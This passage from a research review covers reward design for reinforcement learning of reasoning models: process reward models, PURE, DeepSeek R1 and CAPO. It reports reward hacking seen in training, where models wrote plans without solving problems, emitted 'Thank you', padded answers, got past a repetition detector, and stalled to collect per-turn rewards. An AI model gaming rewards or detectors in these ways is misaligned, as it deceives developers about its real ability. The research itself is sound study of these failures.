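Designers who keep γ at 1 can control length through the reward instead. Yang and colleagues describe ThinkPrune, which gives no reward to answers above a token limit and tightens that limit during training. DAPO subtracts more from the reward the further an answer runs past a threshold. These methods penalise only excessive length, whereas discounting affects every token. But the designer has to choose the limits by hand, and Yang and colleagues note that researchers have yet to study how such penalties interact with discounting.

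### Scores for each step of reasoning

A reward for the final answer leaves the reasoning unchecked. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that this reward can encourage a model to guess the answer and invent the reasoning. Process rewards are meant to prevent this by scoring each intermediate step. They also give the model feedback when it never reaches a correct answer.

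The scores usually come from a second model, called a process reward model. Designers can train it on steps that people labelled as right or wrong, as in the PRM800K dataset. They can also label steps automatically, by having a model finish the solution many times from a given step and recording how often it succeeds. The two kinds of label measure different things, since a correct step, such as restating the question, may not raise the chance of success.

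Process reward models work well for choosing among finished answers. Developers commonly have a model write many answers, rate each one by its lowest step score and keep the best. In reinforcement learning, however, the standard return adds the step scores. Suppose one answer has step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and another has 0.8 and 0.8. The first probably contains an error, but its total is 1.9, compared with 1.6 for the second. Lowering γ doesn't help, because the first answer has the higher discounted total at every γ.

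Adding up the scores also rewards padding, since every extra step with a positive score raises the total. Averaging them would put the two answers in the right order but could still hide an error. An answer with nine steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1 averages 0.82, which is higher than 0.8. Rewarding only the change in the estimated chance of success would remove the incentive to pad, as with potential-based shaping, but raw step scores don't measure that change.

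### Rewarding the weakest step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) brought the minimum step score into training with a method called PURE. Each step up to and including the worst one gets a return equal to the worst step's score. Later steps get zero because they did not cause the error.

They implemented this by changing the scores and leaving the rest of the training code alone. They multiplied each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), with the weights adding up to 1. T controls how strongly the lowest score dominates. With T at 0.1, the scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 become roughly 0.0003, 0.0003 and 0.0999, so their sum is close to 0.1. The scores 0.8 and 0.8 become 0.4 and 0.4, which sum to 0.8. The better answer now has the higher return, and extra steps no longer raise it. The equivalence holds only when γ is 1, because discounting would shrink the penalty for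 an error late in the answer.

In one nine-step answer from their training runs, the first three steps planned a solution and the other six carried it out, with mistakes. When the researchers added up the scores, the three planning steps had positive advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and every later step had a negative one. Training on such answers teaches the model to plan and then stop. When they used the minimum score instead, every step had a negative advantage, and the first mistake received the largest penalty.

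In full training runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the summed version collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average score on five mathematics tests was around 30, compared with 39.5 before training. The version with the minimum remained stable for more than 200 steps. The table shows average scores on the same five tests for three base models:

| Base model | Before training | Step scores only | Correct answers only | Both |
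|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |

Agents with step scores needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on the MATH-500 test. The combined version used known answers for only a tenth of its 8,000 problems and did best in every row. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, most of its advantage comes from AMC23, a 40-question test where it scored 82.5% and the other two versions scored 60%. On the remaining four tests, the three versions averaged between 45 and 46.

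### How models exploited the step scores

Cheng and colleagues observed three failures during training. In the first, which happened when they added up the scores, the model wrote plans without solving the problem.

In the second case, the model put its whole solution into one very long step, leaving no separate steps to check. The cause was the baseline, the amount the algorithm subtracts from a score to judge whether it is better than usual. The researchers had subtracted the average step score at every step, so answers with more steps lost more. Spreading the baseline over tokens instead of steps fixed this.

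In the third, the model wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right and scores each step without information about whether anything follows, so it gave these harmless sentences high scores. Taking the minimum doesn't prevent this, and may encourage it, because each added step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Every run that relied only on step scores eventually showed reward hacking. In the main experiment it appeared at training step 270, but the table gives results from the best saved version of each model, which leaves out the later decline. Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this failure.

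A reward for correct answers can also be exploited. In another run, which combined both rewards but doubled the weight on step scores, the model began producing long, repetitive answers that the checking program still marked as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. The researchers tried giving no reward to answers a repetition detector flagged, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

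### Why DeepSeek left process rewards out

DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on answers that a program could check. In its 2025 report on the model, it lists process rewards among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. A single step in general reasoning is hard to define. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are difficult to collect at scale. A learned process reward model also leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates training. DeepSeek found such models useful for ranking finished answers, but judged that their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the extra computation.

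The PURE experiments support the point about reward hacking, since the model eventually exploited even the best version that used step scores alone. They also suggest that DeepSeek's conclusion does not apply to every design, because a few known answers kept training stable. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a wider review by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), also finds mixed results. Process reward models are often better than models that score whole answers for selecting or searching for solutions, but their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear, and rewards for the final answer can do better.

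Step scores can also be given less weight than the final answer. In *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary language model lists the wrong steps in each answer, either in one pass or by voting over several. Each token gets a reward of 2 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and loses 1 if it belongs to a wrong step. Tokens in a correct answer therefore get at least 1 and tokens in a wrong answer get at most 0, so a correct answer always ranks higher.

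The relative weights matter. When Xie and colleagues penalized wrong steps too heavily, answers became longer, the average reward per token rose and accuracy fell. The model was writing many simple, correct steps, which lowered the share of tokens in wrong steps. With the weights at 2 and 1, the method consistently outperformed training on final answers alone with Llama and Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues also found that step penalties can slow learning at first and become more useful later, when many answers are correct and differ mainly in the quality of their reasoning. The best weight may therefore change during training, as the best γ can.

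### Rewards for each turn of an agent

The case for intermediate rewards is stronger when a language model acts as an agent, because its episodes are much longer. Zhang describes typical tasks as taking 10 to more than 100 turns and hundreds of thousands of tokens. In one software engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an agent fails because of one bad tool call on turn 3, a single final reward penalises dozens of sensible later actions as much as the mistake.

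GEM provides some evidence for algorithms that give each turn its own credit. GRPO did reasonably well on three single-turn reasoning tasks but did worse in number guessing and Sudoku, where the environment gives rewards on every turn and GRPO combines them into one total. REINFORCE with normalised returns matched or beat GRPO and PPO in all eight environments. PPO did best among the established methods on the hardest Sudoku task but poorly on Minesweeper. These comparisons don't show that adding turn rewards helps, because all the algorithms received the same rewards.

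In number guessing and Sudoku, the rules of the game also determine each reward. Few real tasks have rules that do this. A web search or an edit to a program may look sensible but not help, so the designer needs a model to judge it. Zhang examined in detail 42 methods for dividing credit and found that 32 explicitly addressed the difficulty of checking intermediate steps.

Records of past episodes may not even show whether an action helped. Suppose an agent searches the web whenever a hidden server is busy, uses stored data whenever the server is free, and succeeds every time. Searching might always have worked while stored data would have failed half the time, or the reverse might be true. The records would be identical either way. Zhang proves that without further assumptions, text histories, actions and outcomes may not be enough to determine whether an action raised or lowered the chance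 of success. To find out, the researcher has to restore the exact situation, try a different action and compare the outcomes, which is feasible in a game but often impossible on a live website.

Yang and colleagues add that every extra reward gives a language model something new to exploit. By the end of July 2026, Zhang had collected 69 papers on dividing credit in language model training, but did not rank the methods because their experiments differ too much to compare. The evidence so far supports using turn rewards where reliable rules can calculate them, but it is still unclear how useful they are on open-ended tasks.

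Turn rewards also make the choice of γ matter again, because an agent may delay finishing to collect more of them. Suppose an agent gets 0.05 for each tool call that a judge approves and 1 for completing the task, with a limit of 64 turns. With γ at 1, completing the task on turn 20 earns 2.0, while making approved calls until the limit earns 3.2. With γ at 0.9 per turn, finishing earns the higher return, but only by about 0.01 if the task takes 40 turns. Ordinary training noise could easily hide a difference that small.
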